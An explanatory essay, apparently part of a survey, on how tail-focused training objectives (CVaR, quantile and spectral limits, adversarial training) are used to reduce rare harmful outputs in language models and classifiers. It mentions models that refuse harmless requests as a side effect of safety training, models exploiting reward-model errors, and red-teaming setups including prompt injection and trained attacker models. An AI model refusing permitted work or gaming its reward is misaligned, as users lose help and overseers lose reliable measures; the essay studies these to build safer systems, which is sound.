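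Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. According to *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have tended to limit the average because this is easy to implement, although it does not keep a system within its safety limits with high probability.

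A model can also lower its average cost by making safe answers even safer, for instance by refusing harmless requests. This may partly explain why Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful responses, a weakness described in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### What to limit instead

A tolerance for harm requires a severity threshold and a limit on how often outcomes may exceed it. The most direct version is a limit on a quantile, such as a rule that at most 1% of responses may have a harm score above 5. Here α, the failure rate that the developer will accept, is 0.01.

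*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes Quantile-Guided Alignment, a method that lets users set targets of this kind. Users can ask for improvement at any quantile, or at several, and for more than one type of reward. The method enforces these targets by adding terms to the reward. In experiments on conversation and code generation, it significantly improved quality in the chosen tails and maintained overall performance.

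Limits on quantiles, CVaR and other measures of the tail can disagree about which model is safer. Consider three models that each give 1,000 responses, where every harmless response has a cost of 0:

| Model | Harmful responses | Cost of each | Average cost | Quantile, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.01 | Spectral measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 6 | 0.12 | 6 | 6 | 0.35 |
| D | 8 | 100 | 0.80 | 0 | 80 | 2.38 |
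| E | 500 | 6 | 3.00 | 6 | 6 | 5.25 |

Model D is the only model that passes the quantile limit of 5, though its failures are by far the most severe. It passes because those failures make up less than 1% of its responses, and a quantile limit restricts how often failures occur, regardless of their severity. Such a limit is reasonable for a harm that either happens or doesn't, such as leaking a password, but not for one that can be mild or catastrophic.

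CVaR accounts for severity and ranks D as the worst model. A CVaR limit is also stricter than a quantile limit with the same α and threshold, because the average of the worst 1% can't be lower than the point where the worst 1% begins. But C and E have the same CVaR, although E produces 25 times as many harmful responses, because once harmful responses fill the tail, adding more of them doesn't change CVaR.

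A spectral measure works like rank-weighted welfare, with responses in place of people. It gives some weight to every rank, and the weight never falls as the harm increases. The table uses the weight 3q², where q is the response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the least harmful to 1 for the most. The middle response has a weight of 0.75 and the worst a weight of 3. By this measure E is the worst model, because its 500 moderate harms outweigh D's eight severe ones. Steeper weights would reverse that. Choosing the weights therefore means judging how many moderate harms are as bad as one severe harm.

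With CVaR alone, α sets both where the tail begins and how much extra weight it gets. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) separates these choices in a method that steers an image generator without retraining it. The method mixes the average cost with CVaR, using one setting for the size of the tail and another, between 0 and 1, for the tail's weight relative to the average.

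### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, put CVaR directly into RLHF, the standard recipe of training on a reward model. They use a single reward model and no separate cost limit. In their main experiments, GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews positively, and to complete Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxic language. The procedure is as follows:

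1. Fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it can already produce some good completions.
2. Draw a batch of prompts (128 in the film-review and Wikipedia tasks) and let the model complete each one.
3. Score every completion with the reward model.
4. Keep the completions with the lowest scores and discard the rest.
5. Update the model on those completions, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.
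6. Repeat with a new batch, keeping a smaller share over time until the share reaches α.

The last step exists because a model trained only on its failures has little chance to learn what success looks like. Training uses the whole batch for the first 30 rounds, then a share that shrinks at a constant rate. For film reviews (α = 0.4), the number of completions used fell from 128 to 52 by round 185 of 194. For Wikipedia comments (α = 0.2), it fell to 26 by round 274 of 288.

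The chosen α therefore applied only to the last 10 to 15 rounds. Averaged over the whole run, the model learned from about 73% of its film-review completions and 62% of its Wikipedia completions. Anyone who takes α = 0.2 to describe the whole run would think training concentrated on the tail much more than it did.

Chaudhary and colleagues compared the result with ordinary RLHF on the prompts that were worst to begin with. Higher scores are better, and the figures for the two trained models are averages over three training runs:

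| Task | GPT-2 before training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments (non-toxicity) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text (non-toxicity) | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film-review gain is the largest but also the least certain. Results varied so much between runs that the gap of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from three runs. The gaps on the toxicity tasks are at least five times their standard errors.

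The risk-averse model was slightly less fluent than the model trained with ordinary RLHF. Its perplexity on the film reviews was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to a sample of normal text. The researchers think the risk-averse model changed its language more aggressively to meet its objective.

They also ran one test with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, but it got through only 70% of the training data. The score on the worst prompts was −1.11, against −1.51 for ordinary RLHF, and perplexity was 23.0 against 22.1.

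In the same test, the average reward over all prompts also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24. This is odd, because a model trained on its worst cases should not achieve a higher average than a model trained to maximize the average. Ordinary training may not have finished, or the risk-averse model may have gained reward by moving further from its starting point. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of how much average quality a developer would have to give up to improve the worst cases.

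The tasks also involve nothing close to severe harm. One film-review prompt calls the movie awful and the plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The reward model gave this a good score, but it isn't clear that the answer is safer than an honest negative review.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu and colleagues return to Safe RLHF and replace its limit on the average. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from the idea of stochastic dominance. A model is safer than a reference model in this sense if, for every level of cost, it is no more likely to exceed that level. Equivalently, if one sorts the costs of both models, the safer model's cost is no higher at any rank. In training, RAD requires that

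the average over all ranks of [ weight × max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ] ≥ κ

where κ is the improvement that the developer demands. The weights are the same as in a spectral measure. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and weights of 1/α on the worst fraction α correspond to CVaR.

This requirement is weaker than dominance because it adds up the improvements and ignores the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model gives 100 responses with a cost of 0, and the new model gives 99 with a cost of −12 and one with a cost of 500. With κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the new model passes under both equal weights, where the improvement is 11.88, and CVaR weights at α = 0.1, where it is 10.8, even though its CVaR rises from 0 to 39.2. It would fail under Safe RLHF with the matching limit of −10, because its average cost is −6.88.

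Chittepu and colleagues prove that the spectral measure falls by at least κ if the new model is no worse at any rank with weight. They add that the ranks where it is worse typically disappear as training nears its end. That makes the example above unlikely, but the constraint itself does not rule it out.

The RAD experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. After Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 93% of responses as safe. RAD with CVaR weights at α = 0.1 raised this to 97%. Smoother spectral weights gave 94% to 96%, and equal weights gave 92%. A weight concentrated around a single quantile gave 88%, with large differences between runs.

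The CVaR version had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its answers scored lower on the reward model's measure of helpfulness. A tail-focused objective should produce this trade-off when reducing the tail cost conflicts with reducing the average. Most of the smoother weights kept helpfulness about the same as under Safe RLHF.

The differences were smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, compared the answers in pairs and rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, a gap well within the variation between runs. A spectral version with the weight 3q² did better, rated less harmful on 30% of prompts and more harmful on 21%.

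### Risk at every token

Zhang and colleagues apply the risk measure to each token instead of to the whole response. Their method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), trains the language model directly on preference pairs, first for helpfulness and then for safety. It builds on *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which used a similar measure with a single objective.

RSA uses a nested risk measure, which it calculates backwards from the end of the response. At each token, it takes the CVaR, or an exponentially tilted average, over the ways the response could continue, and uses the result in the calculation for the previous token.

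This nested measure is stricter than taking the CVaR once over complete responses. Suppose a response has two tokens, each with an independent 50% chance of going wrong, and the cost is 8 if both do and 0 otherwise. Among the worst half of complete responses, half have a cost of 8 and half have a cost of 0, so the ordinary CVaR at α = 0.5 is 4. The nested measure starts with the second token. If the first token has already gone wrong, the worst half of the continuations have a cost of 8. The measure then moves back to the first token, where the worst half of the possibilities are those in which it goes wrong, so the nested result is 8. The ordinary CVaR reaches 8 only when α is 0.25 or lower.

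If responses had ten tokens instead of two, α = 0.5 at every token would be equivalent to α of about 0.001 over complete responses. The same token-level α therefore becomes stricter as responses get longer, so it is not a tolerated rate of harmful responses.

The contents of the tail also change. In the loss that Zhang and colleagues derive, the risk measure applies to how much the safety step changes the probability of each token. It directly penalises large departures from the helpful model, while harm affects the loss through the preference labels. Zhang and colleagues do want to control both, and they list drift from the original model as a risk alongside rare, high-impact harm.

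One test of RSA used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions, under attacks that inject malicious content. The CVaR version of RSA recognised 81% of the unsafe cases and correctly cleared 49% of the safe ones. SACPO, the earlier stepwise method without a risk measure, recognised 83% and cleared 23%. The tilted version of RSA recognised 91% and cleared 31%. The main benefit of CVaR over SACPO here was fewer false alarms.

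A model that can recognise harm may still cause it, so this is indirect evidence about the tail of the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues tested those answers with 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, using the language model DeepSeek-R1 as judge. RSA did better overall than Safe RLHF and SACPO, and its safety scores varied less. But a failure that happens once in a thousand answers would probably not appear in a test of 83 prompts.

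### Failures too rare to sample

Training that learns from a model's own responses has a similar difficulty, because it can directly correct only the failures the model produces. In Chaudhary and colleagues' film-review run, GPT-2 wrote about 25,000 completions, so a failure that occurs once in a million completions would have had about a 2.5% chance of appearing at all. A smaller α doesn't help, because the worst fraction of a sample can't include a failure that isn't in the sample. The problem grows as training succeeds, because the remaining failures become harder to find.

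Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second model to find them. Their method, RePULSe, defines a target distribution in which the probability of each response is proportional to

the main model's probability of the response × e^(−β × reward)

This is exponential tilting, with β as t and the negative reward as the loss. A response is likely under the target distribution if it is bad and the main model might produce it. The second model learns to approximate this distribution, and its training encourages it to cover many kinds of bad response instead of repeating one.

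At each step, the main model learns from its own responses in the usual way. The second model also writes responses. The algorithm reweights these to match the target more closely and trains the main model to be less likely to produce them. Another setting controls how much this second part of the training counts. RePULSe has no tail fraction, so this setting and the earlier one determine the emphasis on rare failures.

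In the first test, a language model completed the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With so few possible completions, the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list, mostly of swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while RePULSe kept reducing it and achieved nearly the same average reward.

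They then used two models, one with 135 million parameters and one with about one billion. RePULSe gave a better combination of average reward and failure rate, particularly at low failure rates, even though its main model received half as many updates as the comparison models.

That result depends on training for long enough. When a weaker penalty allowed the models to keep improving, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did better. RePULSe may also struggle with a model that is already well trained, because such a model fails so seldom that the second model has little to learn from. A developer concerned about one-in-a-million failures would most need the method for such a model. RePULSe also deliberately trains a model to be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do significant damage if somebody stole or leaked it.

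### Can the scores be trusted in the tail?

An important objection to this whole approach is that reward and cost models are likely to be least reliable in the tail. Severe failures are rare in their training data, and selecting the lowest-scoring responses also selects those the model scored too low by mistake.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The reward model gives very low scores to eight of them, and also to 2% of the harmless ones. The bottom of the ranking then contains eight harmful responses and about 20 harmless ones, so a developer who trains only on those 28 trains mostly on false alarms. The two harmful responses that the reward model missed get no weight. The same scoring errors affect training on the average, but each one has only a thousandth of the total weight.

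The objection also applies to much of the evidence. Chaudhary and colleagues used the same scoring models for training and testing, and Zhao and colleagues defined a failure as a response whose reward fell below a threshold. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from learning what the scoring model rewards. Consistent with this, RAD's CVaR version had a clear advantage according to the cost model it trained on, but almost none according to an independent judge on new prompts.

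Chaudhary and colleagues reply that a single reward model works well when it accurately reflects safety for the task. That is true, but whether the model does so is the point in dispute. Their toxicity scorer has an AUC of 0.98, which means it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 98% of the time. This is an average over all such pairs, so it could hide poor performance on the most extreme cases.

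Zhao and colleagues choose the failure threshold more practically, by reading samples of the output. They set it low enough that most responses below it were egregiously bad. Nonsense and irrelevant answers usually scored badly too, but stayed above the threshold. The researchers accept that this misses some harmful responses. They also keep a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to stop the main model from exploiting errors in the reward.

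*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a calibration method to address disagreement between human and automatic scores. Calibration needs human judgments, which are expensive, and rare harms need the most. To find ten examples of a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses, people would have to read about 100,000 responses. Without calibration, α = 0.01 refers to the 1% of responses with the worst scores, which may not be the 1% that do the most harm.

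## The view that training should assume an adversary

A third view is that developers should train a model as if an adversary will search for its worst case. A failure that happens once in a million ordinary queries won't stay rare if people look for it, because anyone who finds the prompt that triggers it can use it every day or publish it. On this view, the choice of tail setting is a judgment about which adversaries the model should withstand and how much ordinary users should give up for that protection.

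### Chance and deliberate search

Testing an image classifier with random changes to its inputs can give almost no warning of how it will perform against an adversary. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained a model in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model classified 94% of new photographs correctly, and 91% after small random changes to the pixels. When a computer searched for the worst changes within the same limits, accuracy fell to 1%.

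The argument applies only where somebody wants the model to fail and can keep trying. For example, if a model refuses to help with weapons, some people will rephrase the request until something works. But few people try to make a hospital's model recommend the wrong dose, so it makes sense there to limit how often the model makes such errors and how bad they are.

### The inner search and the outer step

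Adversarial training builds this search into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it what became its standard form:

the minimum over models of the average over examples of [ the highest loss that any allowed change to the example can cause ]

Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the allowed version of each example that gives the current model the highest loss, and the outer step updates the model on those versions. Mądry and colleagues trace such min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them in the 1930s and 1940s.

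If the highest loss is low enough, no allowed change to that example can fool the model. But the search only estimates the highest loss. To test this estimate, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at nearly the same loss almost every time. This suggests that similar methods won't find a much higher loss, though one could still exist in places they rarely reach.

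The maximum applies only within each example. The objective still averages across examples, so training can favor examples that are easy to protect over harder ones.

When the adversary's powers are limited, the training objective again depends on a tail fraction. *ACREL* (Godbout, Heuillet and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who can make bad events more likely, but can't make any sequence of events more than η times as likely. It proves that the best defence is to maximise CVaR at α = 1/η, which matches the cap of 1/α in the reweighting formula for CVaR. The adversary would need η = 1,000,000, or α = 0.000001, to turn a one-in-a-million failure into a certainty, whereas someone who can type the prompt that causes the failure has no such limit.

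### Which attackers count

The allowed set determines which attacks the training covers. For images it is usually a radius, the most that any pixel may change. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They point out that a radius above 0.5 would let an adversary turn every image the same grey, so no classifier could tell the digits apart.

Text has no equally natural radius for the changes an attacker may make. *MixAT* (2025) lists several sets of allowed changes for language models, including rewording a request, adding text at the end, and slightly changing the numbers that represent the words inside the model. Choosing among them means deciding whom to defend against. The attacker may be a user who rewords a forbidden request. In prompt injection, the attacker is someone who hides instructions in a web page or document that the model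 reads, and the user is the victim.

How hard to search for attacks is a separate choice, and it amounts to an assumption about the attacker's time and money. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, training against a quick one-step search at a large radius gave no protection against a more thorough one. The effort used in testing also affects the measured result. Their digit classifier scored 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures robustness by how much computation an attacker needs to break a model, which is more informative than a success rate at one level of effort.

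### What ordinary users give up

A third setting controls how much ordinary performance counts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method called TRADES, which minimises

the average over examples of [ loss on the original + w × the largest change in the prediction within the radius ]

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs, and the second rewards answers that an attacker can't change. (The paper writes w as 1/λ.) On CIFAR-10, the choice of w had a large effect:

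| w | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising w from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points under attack and loses 5 on ordinary photographs. A developer who cared only about the total number of correct answers would take that second step only if attackers supplied at least 47% of the inputs. If they supplied 1%, the developer would have to consider an error under attack about 88 times as bad as an ordinary one to justify the step. Any reasonable choice of w therefore depends on how much harm attacks do and how common they are, even though the argument for assuming an adversary started by setting aside how often bad inputs occur.

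The same paper gives a simple example of how the two aims can conflict. Points lie on a line, and their correct label alternates between two classes in intervals as long as the radius. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can move any point into the next interval and change the classifier's answer, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

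The example is a little unfair because the perfect classifier's answers at the new positions are also correct. The objective counts them as errors because it keeps the old label. Part of a trade-off can therefore come from a radius large enough to change the right answer.

That can't explain most of the accuracy lost on photographs, where the changes are barely visible. Network size also matters there. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong adversary gave the same answer for every image, while larger ones learned to resist attacks. The difficulty of the task matters too. On handwritten digits, raising w from 0.1 to 5 in TRADES lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

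### Between the average and the worst case

Robey and colleagues think that adversarial training gives up too much for a few very unusual inputs. Their method, probabilistically robust learning, trains a model to withstand most changes instead of all of them. It draws random changes to each photograph within the radius and calculates the CVaR of the resulting losses. Here α, which they call ρ, is the share of these changes that counts, so lowering it moves training from the average change towards the worst one.

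They chose α by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held out of training. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| CVaR over random changes | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

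The CVaR model withstands random changes very well but is almost useless against an attacker, because harmful changes are so rare among random ones that even the worst fraction of a random sample seldom includes them.

Robey and colleagues also prove a result for simple data with two bell-shaped clusters. If a model must withstand all but a fixed share α of changes, the extra error this causes shrinks towards zero as the number of input features grows, however small α is. The extra error does not shrink towards zero when α = 0, which means the model must withstand every change.

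In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) question whether the CVaR method is needed. They compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually gave better protection even against random changes. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, 98.0% of photographs were still classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes after adversarial training, compared with 92.6% after CVaR training.

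These percentages include only photographs that each model classified correctly to begin with. The researchers consider this a correction to Robey and colleagues' code, since being consistently wrong is not useful robustness. But this also leaves out the ordinary mistakes that adversarial training adds, and counting them changes the ranking. Multiplying each percentage by the model's ordinary accuracy gives roughly the share of all photographs that it gets right and keeps right, which is 82.2% for adversarial training and 83.2% for CVaR. Training on plain random noise, with no emphasis on the tail, gives 89.4%.

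Researchers also disagree about how much the most extreme attacks should count. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, search for adversarial examples and then weight them in proportion to e^(−c × loss), so the most extreme count least. This is exponential tilting with a negative t. It improves protection against random changes, and it makes sense if bad inputs arrive by chance. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses distributionally robust optimisation to give harder attacks more weight, which makes sense if someone picks the bad inputs.

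### An early test with human attackers

An early experiment with language models used people as the adversary. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. An injury that the classifier missed stood in for a catastrophe.

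The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts. They then added three rounds of examples that had fooled it: some that contractors wrote by hand, some that the language model GPT-3 paraphrased from those, and some that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested edits.

The researchers set the failure threshold according to how much quality they were willing to lose. Human raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a score of 50% would mean no difference. The researchers made the filter as strict as they could while remaining 95% confident that its score was above 48%. The resulting threshold was about 0.2%, so the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier assigned at least that probability of injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This is tolerable in fiction, where a story can continue in many ways, but a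 factual question may have only one good answer.

Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference in ordinary use, since the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a random test set both before and after the training. Measuring only that miss rate would have hidden both the benefit of the extra training and the fact that a contractor with the tool could still break the final version in under half an hour.

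The remaining failures seemed milder to one researcher, who rated ten per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. But when the researchers attacked the system themselves, they found more serious injuries than the contractors had, partly because they tried different ideas.

### Training language models against other models

Human attackers are slow, so later work has mostly automated the search for attacks. Automated search can also take a lot of computation. *MixAT* cites an earlier method that needed more than 100 hours of processor time to train a seven-billion-parameter model on text attacks. Changing the numbers that represent the words takes much less computation, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) credits this approach with considerable gains against attacks made of real text. But according to *MixAT*, these methods still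 give limited protection against varied text attacks, and it combines both kinds of search.

Other researchers train an attacking model and a defending model together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses one model in both roles. An attacker trained alone soon settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, while self-play attacks stayed varied. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a group of different defenders. As the defenders learned to resist one strategy, the attacker moved on to another, and the gains in robustness carried over to held-out tests.

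The defenders in *GPT-Red* earn reward for resisting an attack and completing their original task. The second condition is needed because a model could resist attacks by refusing everything, and ordinary accuracy plays the same role in TRADES. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) adds its own mechanisms for balancing safety and usefulness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses loss cut-offs to prevent excessive optimisation, set looser than in earlier work to keep the model useful. The balance is hard to get right. In *CHASE* (2026), training against a learning attacker gave broader protection than training on fixed templates, but the model refused many harmless requests about fiction.

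This work has made language models harder to break, but it comes nowhere near proving that no allowed attack will succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* notes that larger models are not consistently more robust, whereas giving attackers more computing power reliably makes their attacks more successful.

Training that reduces accidental harm can help models resist attackers too. Zhao and colleagues found that RePULSe, their method for training on rare bad responses, also made models more robust to attack.

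### Unequal protection

Because adversarial training averages across examples, it can protect some kinds of input much better than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found a large gap on CIFAR-10, even though each class has the same number of photographs:

| Class | Ordinary error before | Ordinary error after | Accuracy under attack before | Accuracy under attack after |
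|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 65.7% |

Cats, the hardest class to begin with, lost the most ordinary accuracy (23.5 points) and gained the least protection (17.3 points). Cars lost 4.3 points of accuracy and gained 65.7 points of protection.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two clusters of points, one tight and one spread out. Adversarial training treats the clusters as if they were closer together. The best dividing line then moves towards the spread-out cluster, so the model makes more errors on the harder class and fewer on the easier one. Lower overall accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

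Unequal robustness between classes becomes a fairness problem when the classes are groups of people. Xu and colleagues warn that a face-recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less than others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps between classes across many datasets and types of model, and reweighting the classes to reduce them lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) instead adjusts the strength of the attack for each class, which raised accuracy on the worst class by 5 to 10 points. A single attack radius can be much more demanding for some groups than for others, even though it may look neutral.

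### Precaution and the edge of the allowed set

Assuming an adversary resembles the precautionary principle in environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In both cases, people act against a possible harm without waiting for a reliable estimate of its probability.

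The reasons differ, though. The precautionary principle is meant for harms whose probability nobody knows. An attacker can cause a harm even if its probability in ordinary use is known to be tiny, so ignoring that probability is sometimes just being realistic about what the attacker will do.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks of their own. Adversarial training has the same problem if it ignores ordinary users, since a model that makes more mistakes can cause harm without any attacker. The Rio Declaration avoids this problem by limiting precautions to cost-effective measures, and TRADES avoids it by giving weight to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

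A more basic objection is that "the worst case" always means the worst case within a set somebody chose. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier resisted changes up to the training radius of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. They limited the change to each pixel as a rough stand-in for what looks similar to a person, and they say better measures are needed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise credits adversarial training with protection against the types of attack used in training, which is a much narrower claim than safety against any attacker.

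Removing the formal limit doesn't solve this. Ziegler and colleagues let contractors write anything they liked, but the contractors were still limited to what they could think of.

Defenders of the approach can reply that every security standard has a limit. A safe that resists an hour of drilling is worth buying even if two hours would open it. Training can also protect against attacks outside the chosen set. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against attacks that limited the change to each pixel, and it kept much of its accuracy against attacks that limited the total change to the image instead. For language models, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites evidence that training against added text of one length can protect against much longer additions.

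This reply is a persuasive defence of adversarial training, but it implies that the limit is a judgment. A buyer chooses a safe that resists burglars for one hour because few burglars would spend two, or because the contents aren't worth a stronger safe. A developer makes the same kind of estimate about attackers when choosing an allowed set, and readers can't tell from the radius alone what that estimate was.

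## The view that the setting is a technical matter

Many of the engineers who developed tail-focused training wanted models that learned faster or made fewer mistakes overall, and were not trying to be fair, prevent disasters or resist attackers. On this view, a tail setting is like the learning rate, the number that controls how far a model's parameters move at each step. A developer tries several values and keeps the one that does best on validation data (examples held out of training), without expressing a moral opinion.

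### Practical reasons for focusing on hard examples

Hard-example mining is older than deep learning. Sung and Poggio used it in the mid-1990s to train face detectors, according to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016). Almost every patch of a photograph shows something other than a face, and most of these patches are too easy for a detector to learn anything from. Sung and Poggio started with a small set of them, ran the detector, added its false alarms to the training set and trained it again.

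This procedure was too slow for deep neural networks because it froze the model during each search for new examples, and these networks need hundreds of thousands of updates. Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside each update. Their method calculates the loss on about 4,000 candidate regions from two photographs and drops regions that largely overlap with one of higher loss. It then updates the model on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss, about 3% of the original number. On a standard test of finding and labelling objects, the detector's score rose from 67.2% to 69.9%.

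Hard-example mining also replaced a rule that a quarter of the regions in each update must contain objects. Engineers had picked that share by hand, and changing it could lower the score by about 3 points. The rule became unnecessary because when training neglects a type of region, the losses on it rise until the computer selects it.

The stated aim was to make training more effective and efficient, but each update took longer (1.00 seconds instead of 0.57) because the computer had to calculate the loss on every region. Updating on 2,048 regions at once was even slower, though, and that detector scored only 68.7%.

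The best evidence for the technical view is another measurement in the same paper, the average loss over all regions in the training photographs, including the easy ones. Hard-example mining achieved the lowest average of any method the researchers tried. This can happen because training stops long before it finds the best possible model, so the choice of examples affects how good the resulting model is. When focusing on the tail also improves the average, it requires no overall sacrifice that would need justifying.

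A year later, Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss for detectors that process about 1,000 background locations for every object. They chose the focusing exponent γ by testing detectors on 5,000 held-out photographs. The score was 31.1 at γ = 0, 34.0 at γ = 2 and 32.2 at γ = 5. Other formulas that shrink the loss on easy examples worked about as well, so they didn't regard the exact formula as important.

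The researchers also tuned a separate weight for objects relative to background. Without focal loss, the best weight was 0.75, so an object counted three times as much as a background location. At γ = 2, the best weight was 0.25, so an object counted only a third as much. The best weight fell because focal loss had already removed most of the background's influence, not because the researchers had come to think missing an object was less serious than a false alarm.

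Fan and colleagues designed the average top-k loss for data in which one class is rare or a class consists of several separate clusters. They also give a technical explanation of why ordinary training neglects small clusters. The usual loss functions penalise even correct answers if the model isn't confident enough, so training can misclassify a small cluster to make the model more confident about a large one. The top-k loss ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold, which removes much of this incentive. On their artificial data, an intermediate k gave the lowest error rate, so the tail-focused objective reduced ordinary errors better.

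They recommend choosing k on validation data, and they also prove a lower limit for it. Suppose that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time, because some labels are unpredictable. With unlimited data and a common loss function, the hinge loss, the ideal solution is guaranteed to make the same decisions as the best classifier if the tail fraction is above 10%, and cannot do so if it is below 5%. On such data, someone who cared only about the worst 1% of cases would have a moral reason to set α = 0.01 but also a good technical reason not to.

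Group DRO fits the technical view less neatly. It minimises the loss of whichever predefined group does worst, so it is explicitly designed to affect how errors are distributed among groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective alone did not work for large networks. These networks can fit their training data perfectly, so every group's training loss falls close to zero and the worst group's errors appear only on new data.

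To solve this, they combined group DRO with stronger regularisation, which prevents a model from fitting its training data too closely. They either used a larger penalty on the size of the parameters or stopped training early. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on a language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. Whether the worst-off group benefited therefore depended on a setting that few people would think of as moral. But the researchers chose to measure success by the worst group's accuracy, and no technical result required that choice.

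### Ordinary training already favours hard examples

Training on the plain average doesn't avoid the question, because examples whose losses have equal weight can still have unequal influence. With the usual logarithmic loss, an example's effect on the model's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. An example at p = 0.01 therefore has 99 times as much influence as one at p = 0.99. Shrivastava and colleagues considered the objection to their own method that training on all regions would automatically focus on the hard ones, and they tested it in an experiment with 2,048 regions.

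The same thing happens in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Instead, it gives each response the score

score = β × log( its probability under the model in training / its probability under the starting model )

It then trains on these scores with the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model. In each update, a pair's weight is proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the person's actual choice. The weight is 0.88 if the preferred response is two points behind and 0.12 if it is two points ahead, so the pair that the scores rank wrongly has more than seven times the weight of the other.

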